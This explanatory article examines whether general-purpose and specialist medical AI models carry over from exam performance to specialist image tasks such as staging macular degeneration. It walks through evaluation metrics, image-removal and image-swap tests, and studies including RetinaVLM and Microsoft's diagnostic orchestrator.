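# Do general-purpose medical AI models carry over to specialist clinical tasks, and how is the gap measured?

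## What would it mean for a medical AI model to carry over to specialist work?

Medical AI models answer questions about patients, interpret scans or draft reports. The largest, trained on broad collections of text and images, now score at expert level on medical licensing exams and written case questions. But specialists such as ophthalmologists, dermatologists and radiologists spend much of their time looking at images, judging how far a disease has advanced, and deciding who needs treatment and how soon. Published studies seem to conflict on whether exam skill carries over to these decisions, partly because they test different kinds of model, on different tasks, against different clinicians.

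### An eye patient and her scan

Mrs. Webb, an invented patient aged 78, notices that the lines of her crossword grid have begun to look wavy. Distorted straight lines are the most common early symptom of the "wet" form of age-related macular degeneration (AMD), according to MedlinePlus, a US government health information site. AMD damages the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision. Almost everyone with the disease starts with the dry form, in which small yellow deposits called drusen appear. In about one in ten patients, fragile new blood vessels then grow under the macula and leak blood and fluid. This wet form causes most of the sight loss from AMD. Doctors can treat it with injections into the eye that stop new vessels from forming, but no treatment restores sight in advanced dry AMD.

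Mrs. Webb goes to an optician, who takes an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan. OCT uses light waves to produce cross-section pictures of the retina in which each layer is visible, as the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *What Is Optical Coherence Tomography?* explains. An ordinary photograph of the retina shows drusen and bleeding, but the cross-section shows features the photograph doesn't, including pockets of fluid within or beneath the retina. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* counts this fluid among the signs central to staging.

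*Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis* (Holland, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) lists the abilities that the specialist's job requires: finding the signs of age-related macular degeneration (AMD) in the scan, linking them to a stage of the disease, and deciding on referral and treatment. The researchers drew up the list with a team of ophthalmologists because they wanted to train a model to do the job.

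The signs can be tiny. Bright specks called hyperreflective foci may measure only 30 micrometers, less than the width of most human hairs. Several signs also occur in more than one stage, so the ophthalmologist has to weigh them against each other.

Staging means assigning the disease to one of several defined grades. Holland and colleagues used six: healthy, early, intermediate, late dry, late wet (inactive) and late wet (active). Small drusen separate early AMD from a healthy eye, and medium to large drusen make it intermediate. Loss of the pigment layer under the retina makes it late dry. Scarring moves the eye up to inactive late wet, and any fluid within or under the retina moves it to active late wet. The ophthalmologists reported that they often had to rely on intuition beyond these criteria because features overlapped. By contrast, the British guideline, NICE's *Age-related macular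 degeneration* (2018), has no intermediate stage and classes medium and large drusen as early AMD. It also has a separate category for degenerating eyes that contain fluid but no new vessels. The same scan can therefore have two correct stages, depending on which definitions are used.

Referral means deciding whether, and how urgently, a specialist should see the patient. For suspected active wet AMD, NICE tells the optician or family doctor to make an urgent referral, normally within one working day, even if the patient has noticed no loss of vision. Treatment should start within 14 days of the referral, the "two-week" rule that studies of AMD referral often cite. People with early AMD and no symptoms should not be referred to hospital, and people with late dry AMD should be referred only for particular reasons, such as registering as sight-impaired. Urgency therefore does not rise steadily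 with severity. An eye with advanced dry AMD may have much worse vision than Mrs. Webb's and still not warrant an urgent appointment.

Doctors who agree on what an image shows can still disagree about what to do. In the study by Holland and colleagues, junior ophthalmologists did not refer patients whose retinal fluid probably came from mechanical pulling on the retina, because the injections do not help with that. Their senior colleagues wanted the same patients seen immediately to rule out new blood vessels.

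### What an exam question tests

An exam question about Mrs. Webb might read: "A 78-year-old woman reports that straight lines look wavy. OCT shows new vessels and fluid beneath the retina. Which of these five steps should come next?" A candidate needs to recall that the findings mean active wet AMD, which needs urgent treatment. The specialist uses this knowledge too, but whoever wrote the question has already looked at the scan, found the fluid, judged that it matters and put it into words. Exam questions with a picture attached leave more of that work to the candidate, but they still supply a short list of answers, one of which is right. The scan on the optician's screen comes with no such list, and most of what it shows has no bearing on the decision.

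### How a model gets from an image to a sentence

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which defines it as a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to "a wide range of downstream tasks". The training mostly relies on self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict part of the data from the rest, such as the next word of a text or a hidden patch of an image, so no human has to label anything. One common way to adapt the model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset.

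A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Most VLMs that write free text have three parts, an arrangement that *Multimodal AI in Healthcare* (Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal, 2026) describes as "encoder-connector-decoder". The vision encoder turns the image into numbers. The connector converts those numbers into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer.

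RetinaVLM, the model that Holland and colleagues built, first shrinks and crops an OCT image to 192 by 192 pixels. The encoder turns this into a six-by-six grid, with a list of 2,048 numbers for each position. The connector, a single matrix multiplication, converts each list into a list of 4,096 numbers, the length that the language model (Meta's Llama 3, from 2024) uses for a word or piece of a word. These 36 lists are inserted into the middle of the typed instruction as if they were extra words, and Llama 3 continues the text. Everything it can write about this particular retina has to come from those lists, so if a pocket of fluid leaves no trace in them, the language model's medical knowledge can't recover it.

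Developers differ in which parts of a model they train. Holland and colleagues trained only the connector, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged, so the language model kept its existing abilities. Razzaq and colleagues report that Microsoft trained LLaVA-Med, an early medical VLM, in two stages: first the connector alone, then the connector and the language model together, on medical dialogues generated by GPT-4.

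The models also differ in how they handle scans with depth. An OCT, CT or MRI examination is usually a stack of slices, but RetinaVLM takes only one slice. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Google model whose encoder accepts only flat images, so its developers feed it a CT or MRI scan as a sequence of slices. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Neuro-VL, a brain-imaging model whose encoder is designed around the way radiology data is nested, with slices inside scans and scans inside a study.

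### Four kinds of model

The models in this field fall into four kinds, and a result about one kind is weak evidence about another.

General-purpose models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, are foundation models not built for medicine, although their training data includes medical text and images. Broad medical models, such as LLaVA-Med and Google's MedGemma, are foundation models adapted to medicine as a whole. Google built MedGemma on the general-purpose Gemma 3 and developed a medical image encoder for it (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025).

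Single-specialty models learn from the images of one specialty or body region. Examples include RetinaVLM and Neuro-VL, which learned from nearly a million brain-imaging studies at one US health system. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024) describes PanDerm, a skin-disease model trained on more than two million images from 11 institutions.

Single-task classifiers give one fixed kind of answer. Holland and colleagues built one for comparison by taking RETFound, an encoder pretrained on over 700,000 OCT images, and training a final layer with six outputs, one for each AMD stage. Given Mrs. Webb's scan, it returns only a stage. It cannot describe the fluid, and if the hospital changes its referral rules, staff cannot give it the new rules in a sentence, as they could with a VLM.

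Papers name these kinds of model inconsistently. Holland and colleagues describe LLaVA-Med as a generalist model. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, class it as a specialist because they count any model trained mainly on medical data as one. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) uses both labels in one sentence, calling the broad medical model Lingshu a "generalist medical VLM" and an example of "medical specialist VLMs". *RADAR* introduces a model trained only on abdominal CT, yet its subtitle is "An Expert-Level Generalist AI for Abdominal CT Diagnosis". The term "foundation model" is no more reliable. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology*, cover ten foundation models, most of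 them trained mainly on eye images.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that specialist models have only a conditional advantage over general-purpose ones. But the specialists they tested at answering questions in text, LLaVA-Med, Lingshu and MedGemma, are all broad medical models. Their finding may well be right about those models, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether a model trained only on retinal images would beat GPT at staging age-related macular degeneration. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing Neuro-VL separately with general-purpose models, broad medical models, and models for radiology and neuroradiology, so readers can check which kinds it outperforms.

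### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose opticians refer 200 people like Mrs. Webb, and a model flags some of them as urgent. The study also needs a reference standard, which is the answer counted as correct. Here it might be the verdict of a panel of senior ophthalmologists. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Active wet AMD | No active wet AMD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags as urgent | 32 | 16 | 48 |
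| Model does not flag | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches: 32 of 40, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears: 144 of 160, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of its positive calls that are right: 32 of 48, or 67%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its positive calls that are wrong: 16 of 48, or 33%.
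- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. In counts, it is twice the true positives, divided by twice the true positives plus the false positives plus the false negatives: 64/88, or 0.73.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 88%. A model that never flagged anyone would reach 80%, but Mrs. Webb would be sent home.

Some of these figures depend heavily on who is in the study. Suppose the model moves from a hospital's referral list to a screening program of 1,000 people, 20 of whom have active wet AMD. If its sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%, it will correctly flag 16 people and wrongly flag 98. Its false discovery rate rises from 33% to 86% and its F1 score drops from 0.73 to 0.24, though the model hasn't changed. F1 scores from different groups of patients are therefore hard to compare.

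F1 also means different things for different tasks. For urgent referral, Holland and colleagues computed it as above, for the urgent group alone. For the six AMD stages, they first added up the counts over all stages, a variant called micro F1. When a model names exactly one stage per scan, each mistake is a false positive for one stage and a false negative for another, so micro F1 equals accuracy. A score of 0.6 then means that the model staged 60% of the scans correctly, but it doesn't show whether the errors were between neighboring stages or between a healthy eye and a bleeding one.

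The AUC (area under the curve) applies to models that give each case a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC measures only the ranking, it doesn't determine the cutoff between "urgent" and "not urgent", and that cutoff affects patients.

A classifier can miss more malignant tumors even when two common measures, AUC and accuracy, hold steady or improve. In *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on RADAR's image features and tested it on 82 scans from another hospital. It separated malignant tumors from hemangiomas, which are benign growths of blood vessels, with an AUC of 0.96. It called none of the 47 malignant tumors benign, but it called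 14 of the 35 hemangiomas malignant. After the researchers readjusted its outputs to local data, the AUC stayed at 0.96 and accuracy across the three tumor types rose from 65.9% to 76.8%, but the classifier now called six of the 47 malignant tumors benign.

### Three separate gaps

Talk of "the gap" between medical AI and specialist practice runs together three comparisons, each of which needs its own kind of study.

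The exam-to-image gap is the difference between a model's score on written questions and its score on images. Holland and colleagues saw it in GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, which could explain how the stages of AMD differ but could not tell them apart in scans. A clean measurement would keep the disease and the decision the same and change only whether the model receives the findings as text or as an image. Comparing a licensing-exam average with a score on retinal scans does not isolate that change, because the scans may also cover a harder subject.

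The model-to-specialist gap is the difference in performance between a model and clinicians on the same task. Researchers usually measure it with a reader study, in which the model and the clinicians judge the same cases. The size of the gap depends on who the clinicians are. In the retinal study, the "junior" ophthalmologists had between 2 and 15 years of full-time clinical experience, and the two seniors had 25 and 32 years. A model could do better than the optician who referred Mrs. Webb and worse than the ophthalmologist who receives her, and a headline about either result would be true. This gap can also be small while the exam-to-image gap is large, if the images are hard for everyone.

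The test-to-benefit gap is the gap between accuracy on a set of stored images and clinical utility, meaning better decisions, less work or better outcomes for patients. In an example from AMD care that involves no AI, NICE reviewed programs in which patients monitor their own eyes. It found that the programs led to earlier diagnosis of wet AMD, but the evidence did not show that earlier diagnosis led to better sight in the long run. This is puzzling, because NICE states in the same guideline that delay harms vision, and it may reflect thin evidence more than a true absence of benefit. Either way, detection and benefit need separate measurement. NICE's *Quality measures* for AMD services also separate them, counting the share of patients who start treatment within 14 days as a measure of process and loss of vision as a measure of outcome.

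Correctly flagging Mrs. Webb's scan does not by itself change either figure, because the clinic still has to find her an appointment, confirm the diagnosis and give the injection in time. Most studies of medical VLMs stop well before that point. Zhong and colleagues, who tested 18 models on 12 public datasets, say they did not evaluate workflow or patient outcomes.

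## What do exam scores show, and do models use the image?

The evidence that exam skill carries over is strongest when all the information about the patient is text. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) acknowledges that language models now get near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but argues that these exams capture too little of real practice. Even small models do well. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) scored four open models on the MIR, the national exam that ranks doctors for specialist training in Spain. All four came out in 2025 and run on a single workstation graphics card. On the 2024 exam, Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 would have ranked about 626th. MedGemma, built on the same model with extra medical training, would have ranked about 1,387th, which was still high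 enough for a training post in ophthalmology.

These ranks are rough estimates. MedGemma's could be anywhere from 250 to 3,883, and the researchers call the 2024 placements optimistic. All four models did at least as well on the 2025 exam, which was held after their release, so leaked questions don't seem to explain the scores.

Three general-purpose models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also outscored two AI products built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks in a *Nature Medicine* study, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a *Science* study in which OpenAI's 2024 model o1 beat physicians at difficult diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency department cases.

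### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The best argument for carry-over is a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which *Science* published in October 2026. The system had to solve 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test, in which a doctor or AI system starts with a short summary of the case and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", reveals a finding only when asked for it, and the researchers add up the cost of visits and tests. This is much closer to clinical practice than a multiple-choice exam, because nobody has picked out the relevant facts or supplied a list of answers.

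MAI-DxO organizes an existing model by having it play five doctors, as the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the others' current view. The remaining two watch the cost and check the work.

In one case, a patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

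Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of the hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases.

The physicians were family doctors and general internists. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that patients with diseases this obscure would normally be referred to specialists or a team from several departments, none of whom took part. The size of the lead also depends on which resources the doctors can use. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that an earlier version of the system solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of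 a group of experienced physicians, which puts those physicians at roughly 20%. The system's score hardly changed between the two reports, while the human score rose by more than half. Access to references may explain much of that rise, though the two groups of doctors could also differ in other ways.

The study used simulated cases built from published records, so it could not show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a hospital study with real patients. The researchers found that much of the improvement came from the underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best. This strengthens the case for general-purpose models, although Microsoft's arrangement also contributed to the improvement.

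However, like a written exam question, the study doesn't test whether a system can identify an abnormality from an image, as specialists who work from images must. A system that requests information about a scan gets a description in which someone has already named the abnormality.

### What happened when eye questions came with pictures

In *Performance of foundation models vs physicians in textual and multimodal ophthalmological questions*, Rocha, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and doctors at several levels of training on multiple-choice questions with and without images. The questions came from a textbook that doctors use to prepare for the final written exam of Britain's Royal College of Ophthalmologists. Testing ran from September 2024 to March 2025, and the models, all of the GPT-4o generation, have since been superseded.

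On text questions the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.7%. That was 9 points above ophthalmology trainees, 35 points above junior doctors, and within 1.3 points of expert ophthalmologists. On questions with images or tables the order changed:

| | Text questions | Questions with images or tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 57.5% |
| Gemini | 62.6% | 35.0% |
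| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 50.7% | 25.0% |

Experts scored between 70% and 85% on the picture questions, and trainees between 62.5% and 80%. Claude had matched the experts on text questions but scored more than 20 points below the weakest expert on these. The experts did about as well on the picture questions as on text, which suggests that the picture questions were not harder for everyone.

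The scores on the image questions are imprecise. They are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a set of only 40 questions, so a single answer moves a score by 2.5 points. GPT-4o scored below the experts and 15 points above the one junior doctor, but neither difference was statistically significant. Claude's 30-point drop is too large to be explained by a few unlucky questions, but the ranking of the models could easily change with questions from another textbook.

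A model may score well on picture questions by working out the answers from the surrounding text. This makes a high score harder to interpret than a low one, which at least shows that something went wrong.

### Taking the image away

Suppose an exam question reads: "A 78-year-old woman reports that straight lines look wavy. Her OCT scan is shown. What is the diagnosis?" A model that answers "wet AMD" could have found fluid in the scan. It could also have reasoned that wavy lines at 78 usually mean wet AMD, which a good student could do with the picture covered. Researchers separate the two by holding the words fixed and changing the image:

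1. They score the model on a set of questions with the correct images.
2. They ask the same questions again with the images removed.
3. They ask them a third time with an image from a different patient or question.
4. They compare the scores, and also count how many individual answers changed.

If a model scores the same in all three rounds, it earned its marks from the text alone, so the score is not evidence that the model reads scans.

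The model may be using the images even if they don't change its score. Out of 100 questions, the correct image might fix eight answers and make eight others wrong, leaving the total unchanged. This is why it helps to count changed answers as well. If none change, the images had no effect on the model's choices, but if many change and the score stays the same, the images affected its choices without improving the score.

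Removing the image has another weakness because some models refuse to answer without it. Their scores then collapse, so a careful refusal looks like heavy reliance on the image. Swapping in a different image avoids this because the model still receives a picture of the expected kind.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and MedGemma on the 171 MIR questions that came with a clinical image. Gemma 3 scored 67.8% with the correct image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from another question. MedGemma scored 62.6%, 64.9% and 63.2%, respectively. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the researchers estimate that the correct image adds at most about 3 points. Removing or swapping the image changed 13% to 20% of the answers, so the images had some effect, but the gains and losses canceled out.

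Both models answered more than half of the questions correctly in every round (58% for Gemma 3 and 56% for MedGemma), so the text alone was enough for those questions. This is partly because the exam gives full case histories, and a candidate who reads them closely may not need the picture either. Still, MedGemma's score was high enough for a place in ophthalmology training, even though seeing the pictures did not improve its results on the questions that had them.

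Both are models of 27 billion parameters that answered directly, without working through the problem first. Larger models could behave differently.

### A stress test of larger models

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Microsoft researchers (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ran such tests on the leading models of 2025. They used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, that pair a short case with one or more images. They picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. These typically ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and have five options, so random guessing should score 20%.

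| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM, with image | 80.9% | 80.0% | 80.9% |
| NEJM, image removed | 67.6% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| JAMA, with image | 86.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| JAMA, image removed | 82.9% | 74.9% | 82.7% |
| 175 image-dependent questions, with image | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% |
| 175 image-dependent questions, image removed | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% |

GPT-5's score on the JAMA questions drops by less than 4 points when the images are removed, so its 86.6% mostly reflects how well it reads case histories. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the image-dependent questions without their images, far below chance, because it usually declined to answer. Gu and colleagues suggest that declining may have been the better response.

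The answer options seem to help GPT-5 reach 38% without images on questions that should be impossible to answer without them. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, its score without images fell to 20%, exactly chance. Changing the order of the options lowered its score by about 6 points. The researchers attribute the above-chance score to patterns from training, such as how often certain diagnoses come up or which options appear together, and to questions the model may have memorized from the internet. With the images present, unrelated options raised GPT-5's score from 66% to 91%, since wrong answers that have nothing to do with the image are easy to rule out.

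For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of pictures and answers and do not interpret the images in context.

The same results show that GPT-5 does use images, though its headline scores on these benchmarks greatly overstate how much. If it had ignored the new pictures and repeated its old answers, it could have scored at most about 17%, because the 83% that had been right were now wrong. It scored 52%, so it must have followed the new picture in at least a third of the cases. The researchers also concede that the replacement pictures may have been harder to read, which could explain part of the drop from 83%. On the 175 image-dependent questions,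 including the pictures raised GPT-5's score by almost 29 points.

*Nature Medicine* published the stress test in June 2026 under the title *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*; the figures here are from the preprint. GPT-5 had successors by then, and newer models may well beat the individual scores. But in the preprint, performance under stress improved only modestly from one generation to the next.

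This objection applies much less to what the tests showed about the questions. If a model can answer two-thirds of a benchmark's questions without seeing the images, a model that reasons better will answer even more from the text, and its total score will rise whether or not it interprets images better. We can conclude little from a new model's score on such a benchmark until someone also reports its score without the images.

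### Swapping chest X-rays

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, June 2026) reports a more careful version of the swap test. It tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which ask whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, such as fluid around the lung. Five of the systems were vision-language models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and MedGemma 1.5. Two were language models that received only the question, and one was a simple classifier that received only the image.

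The researchers replaced each X-ray twice, once with an X-ray from another patient for whom the correct answer was the same, and once with one from a patient for whom it was the opposite. A model that reads X-rays should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. Using both swaps exposes a model whose answers change at random whenever the image changes. If the images were swapped without regard to the correct answer, those random changes could look like attention to the image.

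LLaVA-Med, the early broad medical model, answered yes to every question whatever it received. Mistral Small 4 changed 15% of its correct answers when the replacement reversed the finding and 14% when it did not, so its changes had little to do with the finding. The other three VLMs (Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5) responded only partly to the finding. They changed about half of their correct answers when the finding was reversed and roughly a quarter when it stayed the same. A perfect reader would change all of them in the first case and none in the second. The simple image classifier did better than any of the three in both cases.

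Plain accuracy does not show any of this. MedGemma's text-only version, which never received an X-ray, scored 55.3% on the whole set, ahead of LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4. On one block of 452 questions, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma 4, but every finding in that block was present, so always answering yes would have scored 100%.

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. On the questions that require the image, Gemma 4 reached 63.4% and the text-only model 53.0%. The image did contribute, but the contribution is small for systems that might help to read X-rays.

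Two of the three radiologists in a reader study read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86% and 82%. The systems scored between 50% and 73%, so the best one was 9 points behind the weaker radiologist. Two readers are too few to measure the gap precisely. The study also did not include the largest commercial models, so its results better reflect what a hospital could run on its own computers than the state of the art.

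The models' stated confidence did not show whether they had used the image either. The researchers blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, to see which correct answers depended on it. The models were no more confident in those answers than in the ones that stayed correct without it. A model that uses the image can still misread it, which is a separate failure.

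### What an exam score predicts

A high exam score is a fair sign that a model can reason from findings that someone else has described. MAI-DxO is good evidence of this because the underlying models kept their skill when they had to choose which questions to ask. Exam scores predict little about image work and can even rank models in the wrong order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, led GPT-4o by 8 points on text about the eye but trailed it by 10 on images.

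Models also score lower on text-only cases from ordinary patients than on exams. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,756 cases from online medical forums where verified physicians had replied, leaving out any discussion that needed an image. Software turned each physician's advice into a checklist, with points for sound recommendations and penalties for harmful ones. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models, with 39.2%.

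A model misses points whenever it leaves out something the physician advised, even if everything it did say was sound, so the figure does not mean that the model got 61% of patients wrong. Between 35% and 48% of the failures came from not applying medical knowledge to the particular patient. Exam questions test this skill only lightly because they include mostly relevant details.

Yan and colleagues also found that 84% of the models did worse on cases from after their training data ended. They suspect that models had already seen some of the older cases, though newer cases may also require newer medical knowledge. The MIR results showed no such drop, so the problem may be worse for some question sources than others.

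A model can also choose the correct answer but reject another option for a false reason. One MIR question described a former smoker whose fingertips had recently become swollen and rounded, a sign called clubbing. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the ground that fibrosis does not usually cause clubbing. In fact, fibrosis is a classic cause. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that 13% to 38% of correct answers, depending on the model, came with at least one unsound reason for rejecting another option. Another language model did the grading, and its mistakes inflated these figures.

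Exams also reward guessing that would be too risky in a clinic. On the MIR, a correct answer earns three points, a wrong one loses one, and a blank scores zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering gains 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 points on average, so it is better than leaving a blank whenever *p* is above 25%. Even on the tenth of questions where they were least sure, the models were right 30% to 45% of the time. None of them could gain by leaving a question blank, so the exam could not test whether they knew when to hold back an answer.

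If a correct answer gains *a* and a wrong one loses *b*, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right, *p*, exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose a wrong decision about a scan like Mrs. Webb's does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. The model should then decide only when its chance of being right is above 90%, and otherwise pass the scan to a doctor. The four MIR models reported an average confidence of 91% to 99% but got only 62% to 76% of the questions right. If a hospital relied on those confidence figures, the models would decide on many scans that they should have passed to a doctor.

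## Can general models stage a disease from an image?

In the fullest test of this question, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o named the right stage of age-related macular degeneration (AMD) for about a third of retinal scans, while junior ophthalmologists got more than three-quarters right. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test on any of its several successors. The evidence on newer models is less direct.

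The main weakness of exam questions that come with pictures is that models can work out the answer from the wording. Staging a scan avoids this, because the models in this test received the same instruction with every scan.

### The AMD staging test

Holland and colleagues used 276 scans from the Southampton Eye Unit in England, all from patients whose scans were not in RetinaVLM's training data. Each was a single OCT slice through the center of the macula. Two of six junior ophthalmologists graded each scan, and a panel of two senior ophthalmologists settled any disagreement. The final labels were 36 healthy, 18 early, 64 intermediate, 25 late dry, 75 late wet (inactive) and 58 late wet (active).

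Each model had to describe the scan and then choose one of the six stages. The researchers added the words "the patient's most advanced AMD stage is", let the model finish the sentence, and took the first stage it named. If the model named none, they counted the answer as invalid.

They tested GPT-4o (which they call ChatGPT-4o) and two broad medical models from 2023, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo. They also tested their own model at two points in its training. RetinaVLM-Base had learned mostly to recognize signs of disease, and RetinaVLM-Specialist had also learned from ophthalmologists' written reports how those signs relate to stages. They compared these models with a single-task classifier built on RETFound.

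The preprint of the study, *Specialist Vision-Language Models for Clinical Ophthalmology* (Holland, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), has the full table of results:

| | F1 score for staging | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Junior ophthalmologists | 0.77 | 0.72–0.82 |
| RetinaVLM-Specialist | 0.63 | 0.58–0.69 |
| RETFound classifier | 0.63 | 0.58–0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.27–0.38 |
| RetinaVLM-Base | 0.30 | 0.24–0.35 |
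| Med-Flamingo | 0.11 | 0.08–0.16 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.07 | 0.04–0.10 |

Always answering "late wet (inactive)", the most common stage, would have been right 27% of the time. GPT-4o did only slightly better. Med-Flamingo either called the eye healthy or gave no valid answer, whatever the scan showed.

GPT-4o was fairly good at separating late AMD from the earlier stages, so it did get some information from the images. But it could not tell healthy, early and intermediate eyes apart, and it confused active wet AMD, the stage that needs urgent treatment, with intermediate, late dry and inactive wet disease.

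Inactive wet AMD was the hardest stage for both RetinaVLM-Specialist and the ophthalmologists. It shares many signs with intermediate AMD and active wet AMD, and may differ from intermediate AMD only by a small scar.

The classifier tied with RetinaVLM-Specialist even though it cannot generate text, so staging alone doesn't seem to require a language model. Holland and colleagues take the tie to mean that both models had reached the best score possible on these scans. The juniors' higher score counts against that, although they had an advantage that the models did not. Both models learned to stage from reports on the same 330 scans, so the small training set could have limited their scores instead.

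### Why the paper gives two scores for GPT-4o

The published article is inconsistent about GPT-4o's score. In the abstract, RetinaVLM-Specialist beats the outside models by 0.63 to 0.33, but in the results section, 0.33 is RetinaVLM-Base's score and GPT-4o scores 0.29.

The 0.29 probably comes from a second GPT-4o run, described in the preprint's supplement, in which Holland and colleagues gave the model detailed written guidelines for telling the six stages apart. This time it used all six stages, but its score fell from 0.33 to 0.29. They chose to report the run without guidelines in the main paper. The results section therefore seems to list the wrong run's score for GPT-4o and to assign its correct score, 0.33, to RetinaVLM-Base, which scored 0.30. The juniors' score also differs slightly, from 0.77 in the table to 0.78 in the text.

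None of this changes the conclusion, because the difference between GPT-4o and RetinaVLM-Base was not statistically significant. The second run also showed that GPT-4o could not apply the rules to the scans even when it was given them.

Image resolution doesn't explain the result either. GPT-4o received each scan at 384 by 384 pixels, while RetinaVLM received the same area at only 192 by 192.

### What the models wrote about the scans

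A model can assign the right stage based on faulty reasoning, so Holland and colleagues also had the two senior ophthalmologists rate 84 written reports on 28 of the scans. Each scan had one report from GPT-4o, one from RetinaVLM-Specialist and one from the junior ophthalmologists. The seniors looked at each scan before rating the report and did not know who had written it.

| Reports rated as | GPT-4o | RetinaVLM-Specialist | Junior ophthalmologists |
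|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Complete | 5 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| Concise | 4 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

"Concise" here meant that the report contained nothing the scan did not support, so it measured invention more than length.

GPT-4o's reports repeatedly described fluid under the retina that wasn't there, in an ophthalmologist's vocabulary that could make them look reliable at first. Since any such fluid counts as active wet AMD, this error can make a healthy eye look like an emergency. It can also make a model look better than it is. A model that reported fluid in every scan would stage Mrs. Webb's eye correctly, because hers does contain fluid.

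GPT-4o also failed to mention, in every relevant scan, the bright material under the retina that points to inactive wet AMD. It missed the main sign of late dry AMD too, which is the extra light that passes through to the layers below when the pigment layer has died.

RetinaVLM-Specialist's reports also contained invented findings, though less often. One report correctly described a retina as healthy but included a small cyst that the senior ophthalmologists could not find. On the same scan, the junior ophthalmologists mistook one type of deposit for a sign of intermediate AMD.

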